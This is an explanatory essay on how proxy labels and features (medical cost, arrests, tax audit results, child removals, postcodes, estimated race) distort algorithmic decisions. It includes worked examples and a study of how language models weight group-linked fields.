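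A count of avoidable hospital visits still measures care received, so it misses people who fall ill and stay at home. But it probably understates the needs of Black patients less than total cost does. In the 2019 study, Black patients had more emergency visits and hospital stays than white patients, and much of the gap in spending came from specialist care and surgery, on which less was spent for Black patients.

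California has tried to address missing care directly. The state Department of Health Care Services' *RSST Transparency Document* (2025) describes a scoring tool for Medicaid members that includes a measure of underuse, which flags people with known health risks who are unlikely to engage with recommended care. A model trained on cost would tend to give these people low scores. As of July 2025, the state had developed and validated the tool but had not decided whether to adopt it formally.

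Commercial vendors have also changed their products, or at least how they describe them. Arcadia, a competitor of Optum, responded to the 2019 study by saying that its score also estimated avoidable emergency visits and unplanned admissions, and that total cost was an optional input.

Cost remains a common proxy, however. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* (2025) reports a study in which AI models identified 41% of high-cost patients, compared with 29% for traditional methods. The AI models used more data, including data on social circumstances, but the measure of success was still cost.

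HFMA, an association of health care finance managers, says that many programmes still rely heavily on past use of services. It mainly objects that the resulting scores tend to identify people who were expensive in the past, not those who will become expensive. A hospital could fix this accuracy problem while keeping cost as the label.

These documents show that cost-based scores and alternatives to them are both still in use, but not how common each is. The 2019 figure of 200 million people is therefore a poor guide to how many people cost-based scores affect today.

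### Need is a proxy too

The hospital wants to enrol the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and it assumes that these are the patients with the greatest need. Even a perfect measure of need wouldn't be enough to identify them if that assumption were wrong. The hospital then uses cost as a proxy for need, which creates a chain of proxies like the one Passi and Barocas found at the car-loan company.

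Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of an avoidable hospital stay, and the programme would reduce that chance to 55%. Another has a 30% chance, which the programme would reduce to 15%. A score that predicts this risk perfectly will rank the first patient higher, but enrolling the second would prevent three times as many stays on average.

Obermeyer and colleagues recognise that finding the patients who would benefit most is a causal question. A hospital would have to estimate how each patient would do with and without the programme. Because it observes only one of these outcomes for each patient, it would need a randomised trial or a careful comparison of similar patients. Predicting need is far easier because ordinary records can supply a label.

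The evidence that need predicts benefit is mixed. Goetschius and colleagues build Maryland's scores on the same assumption. However, in research they cite, offering care coordination to patients at high risk of hospitalisation reduced avoidable hospital stays, emergency visits and readmissions among Medicaid patients but not among Medicare patients. Risk of hospitalisation alone therefore can't have determined who benefited.

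This could also affect the comparison between Black and white patients. If Black patients' diabetes and blood pressure were worse partly because they had received less routine care, a programme that provides routine care might help them more than equally ill white patients. In that case, even a model trained on a perfect measure of health would give them too few places. The programme might instead help them less if the barriers that kept them from seeing a doctor also kept them from using it. The 2019 study measured health rather than benefit, so we can't tell from it which is true.

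## Arrests, tax audits and child welfare reports as labels

Medical spending is a poor measure of need, but a health system has a spending figure for every insured patient. Police forces, tax authorities and child welfare agencies have less complete data. Someone who commits a crime gets an arrest record only if the police find them, and a wrong tax return gets corrected only if someone checks it. These labels record what an institution did, which depends on whom it was watching as well as on how people behaved.

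### Outcomes that appear only after a decision

Researchers call labels selective when the outcome is visible only for people who received a certain decision. For example, a court sees whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases that person.

Suppose 200 defendants look identical in the court's records, but half of them have relatives in the courtroom who promise to supervise them. The judge notices this, but it isn't in the records. Suppose also that 10% of the defendants with relatives present would reoffend if released, compared with 40% of the others.

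| | Relatives present | No relatives present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Released | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Reoffend after release | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Detained, but would have reoffended | 2 | 32 | 34 |

A model trained on the released defendants will estimate a 16% risk for people with these records. The true risk is 25% across all 200 defendants and 34% among those detained. A court that used the model to decide whom to release would therefore release many people whose risk is higher than their scores.

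This would happen even if the court had a perfect record of every offence by the people it released, so it differs from label bias. It would not happen if the judge had relied only on the recorded features, or on details unrelated to risk. The surest remedy is to make some decisions at random. Few people would accept that in a criminal court, but tax authorities routinely audit a random sample of returns.

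### Arrests for violent crime

US courts use risk assessment tools that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. There is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for offences that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic violations. Researchers have therefore often preferred to check these tools against arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. The racial mix of people arrested for violence also roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims describe in national surveys.

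In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested whether arrests are a reliable proxy for violent offending. They used an FBI database of incidents known to the police, including those that never led to an arrest. Their sample had about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, and the police had recorded each person as Black or white. The table shows the share of incidents that ended in an arrest.

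| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

So the gap for violent crime runs in the opposite direction from the gap for drugs. A tool that predicts arrest for any offense combines errors in different directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out for a particular person.

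Much of the gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders.

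Fogliato and colleagues offer two main explanations for why places with more Black offenders have lower arrest rates. Police may put less effort into cases of less serious violence when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

The researchers also adjusted for details such as the weapon, the time of day and whether the victim knew the offender. The racial difference for assaults then almost disappeared, but white offenders' odds of arrest for robbery remained about 27% higher. When the victim was white, white offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested, but this difference was smaller or reversed when the victim was Black. A developer therefore can't fix the label by multiplying every Black or white defendant's risk by a single number.

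These differences can carry over to individual scores. At the arrest rates above, someone in Nashville could score about twice as high for simple assault as an equally dangerous person in Memphis. Because few rapes lead to an arrest, a tool trained on rearrests could also underestimate the danger from sex offenders compared with people who commit aggravated assault.

The study's 16 states may not represent the country, and its records mostly count Hispanic people as white. Some police agencies may leave out incidents that didn't lead to an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high. The database also misses crimes that nobody reports, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations to the police. The results are good evidence that arrests for violent crime measure violent offending unevenly, but they don't establish the total error for any group.

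### How patrols can create their own evidence

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that a police department can decide where to send patrols. If it learns from crimes that patrols discover, its forecasts can affect its own future training data:

1. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, so they record a larger share of the crime there.
2. The software learns from these records and forecasts more crime in the same neighbourhoods.
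3. The department sends more patrols there.
4. The patrols discover more crime, which goes into the records and raises the next forecast.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with census data. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for the human rights research group HRDAG, makes clear that this estimate assumes people commit drug crimes where they live.

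Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although their estimated drug use was about the same. The algorithm was following the old records, so this result did not depend on feedback.

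Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The forecasts for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how the feedback loop could work but not how strong it would be in practice.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a mathematical model to explain why the loop can run away. In the model, one officer visits one of two areas each day, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes recorded so far. Any crime the officer finds is added to the record. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on the department's starting records, so more data never reveals that the areas are alike. When the officer has a 10% chance of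 finding a crime in area A and 11% in area B, all the patrols eventually go to B.

A simplified version, in which the department divides its patrols using only the previous round's records, shows why. Patrols are split evenly at first, so new records from B outnumber those from A by 11 to 10, and B gets 52.4% of the next patrols. B now has both more patrols and a higher chance of a discovery on each one, so its share rises to 54.8%. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a tenth every round, and after 25 rounds B has more than 90% of them. The full model keeps old records, so it changes more slowly, but it reaches the same result.

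Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If discovered and reported crimes count equally and both reflect the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols in this example, close to the 52.4% that its crime rate would justify. If B had twice as much crime as A, it would get 73% of the patrols instead of the justified 67%. The distortion is therefore small when the areas have similar crime rates and grows as the rates diverge.

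The researchers also propose a correction. If patrols go to an area 90% of the time, the department should randomly discard 90% of the crimes they discover there before updating the software. In simulations with Oakland data, this brought PredPol's forecasts close to the right split on average, though the forecasts still varied a lot. But the correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and it may fail if officers look harder in some places than others.

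There is much less evidence from real deployments. The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study did not use predictions that any police force had received, and that there are few independent studies because vendors have refused to release raw data. PredPol replied to its critics that its software doesn't use data on race. That is a weak defence against this criticism, because the Oakland simulation produced its racial gap without such data.

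The feedback loop may not always have been severe. In field experiments in Los Angeles, the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when police analysts chose them. The software forecast property crime, which victims often report themselves, so we would expect less feedback than with drug crime. The experiments suggest that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, but the analysts also relied on police records, so both may have sent too many patrols to the same places.

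According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing the same year, and Oakland banned it in 2021. A ban doesn't correct police records, which can still influence where commanders send patrols. Software like PredPol can't drop location because location is what it predicts, although Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest dropping it from some individual risk scores.

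### Which tax errors count

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't know taxpayers' race and selects many returns for audit automatically. Even so, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which is large given that only about 0.54% of all returns were audited. They studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed.

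The results are ranges because the researchers had to estimate each taxpayer's chance of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They calculated the gap in two ways, one likely to understate it and the other to overstate it. They checked the direction of these errors using North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

Most of the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and claimants face more audits, but the difference in claim rates explained only about a fifth of the gap. Among claimants, Black taxpayers were still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as non-Black taxpayers to face an audit.

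To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know how much tax unaudited people underreported. This is a selective labels problem, which they solved with 71,878 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. These audits examine nearly every line of a return. They then simulated four rules for choosing 1.45% of EITC claimants to audit. Two rules used the true amounts of underreported tax, which the IRS couldn't know in advance, and the other two used a model's predictions.

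| How claimants are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true underreporting of tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The main IRS program for these audits looks for people who claim refundable credits, such as the EITC, without being eligible. A model trained to predict overclaimed credits produces almost the same gap as the IRS's actual selection, while one trained to predict total underreported tax, from any source, reverses the gap.

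This happens because the two targets direct audits toward different mistakes. People often overclaim the credit by listing a child who doesn't qualify, for instance because the child lived elsewhere for most of the year. Random audits found such errors on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of others', by the method that gives the lower gap. The largest amounts of unpaid tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black.

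Prediction errors seem to add to the disparity caused by the choice of target, since choosing people by their predicted overclaims produces a larger gap than choosing those who truly overclaimed most. One possible reason is that the birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's identity, which makes it harder to confirm that a child is eligible.

Overclaimed credits are a poor proxy for unpaid tax, but there are reasons to target them. Congress and the Treasury have long worried about improper payments, and audits that look for overclaimed credits are cheap. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Targeting unpaid tax instead would raise these expensive returns from 3% to 93% of EITC audits. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax found would far exceed the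 extra cost, but the IRS might have to do fewer audits while it trained more staff.

Results from routine audits are a worse label than results from random ones. The IRS conducts most EITC audits by mail and usually disallows the credit if the taxpayer doesn't reply. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the IRS counts these cases as successful audits and uses past results to plan new ones. IRS officials said that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. The IRS could therefore learn to select people who don't answer letters and treat their failure to reply as proof that it selected the right people.

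Even a confirmed error doesn't show that someone meant to cheat. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a similar problem in Britain, where the welfare department wanted to detect fraud but used inaccurate claims, including honest mistakes, as the label.

The IRS has changed its approach since the study. The division that handles most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's tax inspector, TIGTA. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned trials of two machine learning models, one of which looks at business expenses. But the IRS had no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. If the selection method stayed the same, halving the number of audits would halve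 the gap in percentage points, but Black claimants would still be about three times as likely to be audited as other claimants.

Later information is patchy and doesn't show whether the racial gap in audits has narrowed. GAO's latest updates on its six recommendations date from January 2025, when all of them were still open, including one to count audits without the cases where taxpayers hadn't replied. Hood (2026), in *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that audits still focus overwhelmingly on those two groups. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff and collected $3.5 billion less from audits in fiscal 2025. The staff losses may have made complex returns harder to audit.

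### Reports and removals in child welfare

When someone calls a child abuse hotline, staff have to decide quickly whether to investigate, and some agencies use a model to help them. The agency wants to know whether a child is in danger, but maltreatment usually happens at home and the victim may be too young to describe it. Developers therefore train the model on events the agency records, such as another report about the same child or the child's removal from home. The best-known tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts removal within two years of the call.

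Whether a family is reported again depends partly on who sees it. Families in regular contact with public services are seen by more people who might report them, rightly or mistakenly. A model trained on reports would therefore tend to overrate the danger in these families compared with others, just as a model trained on police records overrates offending in a heavily policed group.

Removal is a stricter label, because an agency normally has to find serious grounds for it and satisfy a court. Developers also argue that staff must screen calls anyway, often with little time to read a family's history, and that a model can summarise that history more consistently. Their strongest argument uses evidence from outside the agency. In Allegheny County, they found that children with high scores also had more hospital visits for injuries, which we wouldn't expect if the scores reflected only the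 agency's habits.

Critics reply that removal is the agency's own decision, so a model that predicts it may repeat past judgements about which families are unfit. Public records also contain more information about families who rely on public clinics and benefits than about those who pay for private care. Coston asks whether these tools simply flag families who have more contact with social services. The hospital evidence only partly addresses this concern, because poor children may have more accidents for reasons unrelated to abuse, and neglect often causes no injury that a hospital would treat.

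### When the decision changes the outcome

A further complication in child welfare is that an investigation may lead to help that prevents harm, so a family that would have been dangerous without help can look safe in the data. Coston cites causal work on proxy labels by Guerdan and colleagues (2023), who studied cases where treatment effects and selection are mixed up with errors in the label. They showed that correcting for only one of these problems can still leave a model unreliable.

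In a hypothetical example, 40% of children in group X and 18% in group Y would come to serious harm without help. A child welfare agency visits every family in X, which cuts the risk there to 10%, and none in Y. It learns of 90% of the harm in families it visits and 50% in the others. Its records therefore show harm to 9% of children in each group.

| Estimated risk without a visit | Group X | Group Y |
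|---|---|---|
| Taken straight from the records | 9% | 9% |
| Corrected only for missed harm | 10% | 18% |
| Corrected only for the effect of visits | 36% | 9% |
| Corrected for both | 40% | 18% |

A developer who corrected only for missed harm would send help to the wrong group. Correcting only for the effect of visits would rank the two groups correctly but make X look four times as risky as Y, when it is a little over twice as risky. Correcting for both requires knowing what would have happened to the families in X without a visit, and the agency can't learn this from its own records because it visited all of them.

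The same difficulty affects the other labels, though probably less. A patrol may deter crime as well as record it, and someone who has been audited may file their taxes more carefully the next year.

### Which label is furthest from its target?

There is no common scale for comparing these labels, but they differ a great deal in how well anyone can check them.

| Label | What the institution wants to know | Best outside check |
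|---|---|---|
| Audit adjustment | Tax that people failed to report | Thorough audits of random taxpayers |
| Arrest for violence | Violent offending | Incidents without an arrest, and surveys of victims |
| Arrest for drugs | Drug offending | Health surveys |
| Removal from home | Danger to the child | Hospital records of injuries |

Drug arrests appear to be the least accurate of the labels that researchers have been able to check. Arrests differed 200-fold between areas with similar estimated drug use, a far larger gap than the differences in arrest rates for violence. The comparison is rough because the drug study compares neighbourhoods and the violence study compares incidents, but only a very large error in the drug survey would change the conclusion.

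The error is easiest to fix in tax auditing, because random audits let the IRS measure the outcome it cares about and compare different prediction targets directly. These audits miss some hidden income, but mostly among the very rich, so this should matter little for EITC claimants.

Removal could be better or worse than any of these. No agency investigates families at random, and for good reason, because an investigation is frightening and can end with a child being taken away. It would be more acceptable to investigate a random sample of the borderline calls that staff would otherwise have dismissed. This would show how much danger the current process misses among families whom someone has reported, but not among children whom nobody has reported.

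## Features that stand in for race or sex

Deleting a protected attribute from the data is a weak safeguard. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at a higher rate without knowing anyone's race. If the attribute predicts the label and other features predict the attribute, a model can use those features to recover much of the deleted information, even when every label is accurate.

### How a model recovers a deleted attribute

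Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants from two groups, A and B. Accurate records show that 90% of past borrowers from A repaid their loans, and 70% from B. The groups mostly live apart, so 80% of applicants with northern postcodes belong to A, and 80% of those with southern postcodes belong to B. For simplicity, assume that members of the same group repay at the same rate wherever they live.

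A model given everyone's group will score A at 0.90 and B at 0.70, and the postcode adds nothing. If the lender removes the group from the data, the postcode becomes useful, and the model learns the average for each area, which is 0.86 in the north (80% of 0.90 plus 20% of 0.70) and 0.74 in the south. With a cut-off of 0.80, the lender approves everyone in the north, which means 80% of A and 20% of B. That gap is still large, though smaller than with the group included, when the lender would have approved all of A and none of B. The lender also now rejects people from A who live in the south, although 90% of them would repay.

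More features bring the model closer to the original. Suppose that 80% of A and 20% of B use a certain bank, regardless of where they live. Living in the north and using that bank each multiply the odds of belonging to A by four, so someone who does both has odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. The model scores this person 0.89 and scores someone from the south who uses another bank 0.71. The difference is almost 18 points, compared with 20 when the group is known and at most 12 with either feature alone.

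Johnson calls this difficulty the Proxy Problem. For example, a program that is not allowed to use age to predict who is bad with computers could instead use trust in Fox News, whose median viewer was 65. In a much older case, a program screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School. Its developer had carefully analysed how staff chose between applicants, and a 1988 inquiry found that the program unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names.

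### What it costs to block these features

The lender could also ban postcodes and bank details. Suppose it has money for only half its applicants. If it uses postcodes to choose them, 86% of its borrowers will repay, compared with 80% if it has no information about applicants and chooses at random.

Johnson argues that this dilemma is common because past oppression has shaped society so thoroughly that the best available indicators often stand in for membership of a marginalised group. The more of these indicators a decision-maker stops using, the less accurate the decisions are likely to be. The philosophy department that considers ignoring publication records faces the same choice. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

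But the effect of blocking a feature depends on why the groups differ in the data. Suppose group B also repays at 90%, and the records show 70% only because staff log B's late payments more strictly. Choosing borrowers by postcode then gains the lender nothing, because 90% will repay whichever half it picks. Blocking a feature can even help, as in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' model of arrests, where leaving out neighbourhood improved predictions of future behaviour.

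The loss from dropping postcodes can also disappear if the lender measures the real reason for the difference. If 95% of people with savings repay and 65% of people without, whichever group they belong to, and five sixths of A and one sixth of B have savings, the repayment rates will be the 90% and 70% in the records. A lender that asks about savings then loses nothing by dropping postcodes, and if it lends to the half of applicants who have savings, 95% will repay. But it will approve 83% of A and 17% of B, a slightly wider gap than before, so removing a stand-in for group membership does not necessarily narrow the gap between groups.

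Johnson cautions that academic departments may judge success by standards that already contain social inequalities, so a hiring rule can be accurate by those standards and still reflect the inequalities. A department that also valued contributions to diversity would lose less by giving up publication records, though Johnson notes that this standard would also involve moral and political assumptions. This problem seems to matter less for lenders, since whether someone repaid a loan is fairly clear.

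### Measuring how much the features reveal

Researchers measure how strongly these features stand in for S by training a second classifier to predict S from X. They report its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it scores a random member of the group above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the lending example, a classifier that uses only the postcode has an AUC of 0.80, and one that uses both the postcode and the bank has an AUC of 0.90.

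*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* used this measure to examine when a biased label does the most harm. The researchers took seven datasets and changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training and tuning data, then tested the models on the original labels. The table shows the gap between the two groups' true positive rates, the share of people with a positive label whom the model also labels positive. COMPAS is a set of US criminal records, named after a risk score that courts use.

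| Data and protected attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 1 point | 9 | 48 |
| Census income, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Violent crime rates, race | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Census income, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, skin tone | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
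| German credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Where the AUC was above 0.9, changing all the positive labels widened the gap by 27 to 47 points. In the two datasets with the weakest proxies, the gap hardly changed, as Isley and colleagues' formula predicts.

People can be harmed even when the gap between groups is narrow. In the COMPAS, employment and German credit data, the true positive rate also fell for the advantaged group, because a model that can't tell the groups apart spreads its errors across both.

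The eight rows differ in many ways besides the AUC, such as the size of the disadvantaged group, which makes up 46% of the X-ray data but only 11% of the employment data. A second experiment is therefore better evidence. The researchers removed the features most correlated with the protected attribute, one at a time, and retrained the models. The more of these features they removed, the less the changed labels widened the gap. Removing them made more difference for sex in the census income data than for race in the employment data, where the proxies were weak to begin with.

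The AUC measures how well features predict a person's group, but not how a model uses them. In the lending example, savings have an AUC of 0.83, higher than the postcode's, but they would predict repayment just as well if the two groups had equal savings. The AUC is also an average, so it can be low even when a feature is very informative about the group of a few people. Suppose 5% of women in a dataset attended a women's college and no men did. That feature has an AUC of only 0.525, even though everyone who has it is a woman.

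*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for such cases. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart but writes in a personal capacity. The test finds the value, or range of values, of a feature where members of a group are most concentrated, and flags the feature if the group's share there reaches a threshold.

A single threshold for all groups would be lopsided. If a group is half the population, a 95% threshold flags a feature when some value is 19 times as common among members as among non-members. If the group is 3% of the population, the value would have to be 614 times as common. Sharma instead fixes the strength of evidence, B, and calculates the threshold from the group's share of the population, π:

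T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for the larger group and 37% for the smaller one. Using this threshold is a clear improvement over the colour-coded lists of variables that institutions often keep, according to research Sharma cites. But it tests one feature at a time, so it could pass both the postcode and the bank even if the two together reveal a person's group. An AUC for all the features would catch this, so a lender has good reason to use both measures.

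### Group information in text

A developer can delete the column for race or sex from a table, but a letter or a conversation has no such column. A name or a turn of phrase can still suggest the writer's race or sex, and a language model has learned associations with these details from other people's writing. Johnson cites a study by Caliskan and colleagues in which software trained on 840 billion words from the internet linked stereotypically African American names with unpleasant words more than with pleasant ones.

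Current language models are far more capable, but they also respond to such cues. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) describes tests with 100 legal questions and 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits, in which the models' answers changed with signs of the user's identity. Dialect can also matter in its own right. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that it may be the most important feature to examine when auditing software that flags toxic comments, although a legal audit might still need to compare racial groups.

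### How much reliance does the evidence support?

A model can be right to give different people different answers. A patient's neighbourhood and occupation can be real evidence about their health, so an auditor needs to know how much a model should rely on them. Wu and Xiao (2026) built an experiment in which they knew the correct amount of reliance, described in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*.

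In one experiment, researchers showed language models pairs of simulated patients, each described by six, twelve or eighteen numbers, and asked which patient should have priority. Two thirds of the numbers always predicted how ill a patient was. The rest were proxies, which tended to be higher for patients in a group that the prompt never mentioned. The researchers could choose whether the proxies also predicted illness.

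To measure reliance, they replaced one patient's proxies with the values the same patient would have had in the other group. Reliance is the resulting change, in percentage points, in the model's probability of choosing that patient. They compared it with two standards: the true rule for calculating risk, and a simple statistical model (a Bayesian linear regression) fitted to the same 80 examples the language model saw. They call reliance above a standard "excess" and reliance below it a "shortfall".

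All four language models relied on the proxies even when the proxies predicted nothing. With twelve numbers and 80 examples, the regression's reliance was zero on average, while the language models' reliance was 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Wu and Xiao then made the proxies increasingly predictive, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. For every 10 points that the regression's reliance rose, the language models' reliance rose by only about half a point on average, although a repeated measurement of GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly 3 points. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the evidence supported zero and 21 when it supported 23, so the second figure is probably close only by coincidence.

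Sonnet also sometimes relied on the proxies less than the true rule did. In one test without examples, the proxies predicted illness. When they had names like those of medical measurements, Sonnet's reliance on them was not detectably different from the true rule's, with either six or eighteen numbers. When the researchers gave the same values names to do with neighbourhood and occupation, Sonnet's reliance fell 10 to 12 points short. Developers may have trained the model to be cautious about social characteristics, which may explain some of the shortfall. But a higher "community health index" also suggests that someone needs less help, so the model may just have been interpreting the name sensibly.

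Part of the excess came from how the numbers were presented. Wu and Xiao divided each uninformative proxy into four categories and labelled the categories either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes.

| Model | Reliance with ordered levels | Reliance with arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 points | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
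| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |

The difference was statistically clear for every model except DeepSeek. The models seem to have treated a higher level as a sign of greater need, though nothing in the examples supported this. This could matter because income bands, credit tiers and deprivation scores are ordered scales on which racial groups often differ.

A test with real hospital records, run only on Sonnet, gave mixed results. The researchers replaced a patient's insurance type and admission source, which had no ordered scale, with values typical of the other racial group. This changed the model's choices by only 0.2 points on average. But when they made insurance predictive and switched a patient from a private insurer to Medicaid, the choices changed by 40 points, although the true rule justified a change of only 10.

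Measuring accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed these errors. In one condition, the models' reliance differed by almost 17 points while their accuracy differed by about two. The main experiment used invented patients and a hidden group with no social meaning, so its figures don't estimate racial bias in hospitals, and newer models may behave differently. The results still give good reason to think an audit has to measure reliance separately from accuracy and compare it with how much reliance the evidence supports.

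### Estimating race to check for discrimination

The same correlations can help auditors when race isn't recorded. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but, outside mortgages, generally stops them from asking applicants their race. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) explains that most states don't record race when people register to vote either. Auditors therefore often estimate race from surnames and addresses, as Elzayn and colleagues did with names and neighbourhoods for the tax audits.

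The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of people who have a given surname, then adjusts this for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

Here P(area | race) is the share of all people of that race in the country who live in that area. The figures below are invented and include only two groups to keep the calculations short.

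| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| People with this surname | 30% | 70% |
| Residents of the area | 800 | 1,000 |
| Residents of the country | 40 million | 200 million |
| Share of the group living in the area | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Surname share × relative area share | 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.70 × 1 = 0.7 |
| Estimated probability | 63% | 37% |

The person is more likely to be Black than white, even though most people with the surname and most residents of the area are white. This is because the Black shares of the two groups, 30% and 44%, are both well above the national 17%, and the method combines the two pieces of evidence. A later version, BIFSG, adds first names. If this person's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, 1.2 becomes 2.4 and the probability rises to 77%.

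Both versions assume that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this assumption fails when relatives with the same surname live near one another.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) report in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that these estimates supported a $98 million fine against a major car-loan company. The case was controversial, partly because studies had found that the method tended to exaggerate racial gaps. Xin and colleagues note that insurance regulators are now contemplating such estimates too, in draft testing rules in Colorado and guidance in New York.

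### How errors change the measured gap

Random errors in estimating race make a gap between racial groups look smaller. Suppose Black drivers pay $100 a year more for insurance than white drivers. An auditor estimates everyone's race, but 25% of the people labelled Black are white, and 5% of those labelled white are Black. On average, the people labelled Black will pay $75 more than white drivers actually pay, and those labelled white will pay $5 more, so the measured gap is $70. Xin and colleagues show that the groups are mixed in this way whenever an auditor uses estimated race instead of true race in a regression, and that this can shrink the gap even when the estimates are right for most people.

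Errors in inferring people's group from a proxy often aren't random. Chen and colleagues imagine a city with two neighbourhoods. The richer one has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poorer one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and no one in the poorer one, so it approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group. An auditor who knows only the addresses and assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group will find approval rates of 100% and 0%.

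The auditor could instead count each person in the richer neighbourhood as 70% advantaged and 30% disadvantaged. In this example, weighting by probability gives exactly the right gap, but it fails if the lender treats neighbours from different groups differently. In the second policy below, also from Chen and colleagues, the lender approves 80% and 30% of disadvantaged applicants in the two neighbourhoods, and 70% and 20% of advantaged applicants. The third policy swaps the two groups' rates.

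| Lending policy | True gap | Most likely group | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| Favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours the advantaged group within each neighbourhood | 30 | 54 | 22 |

The weighted method therefore understates the gap when a lender treats members of a protected group worse than their neighbours from other groups, which is the case that should worry a regulator most.

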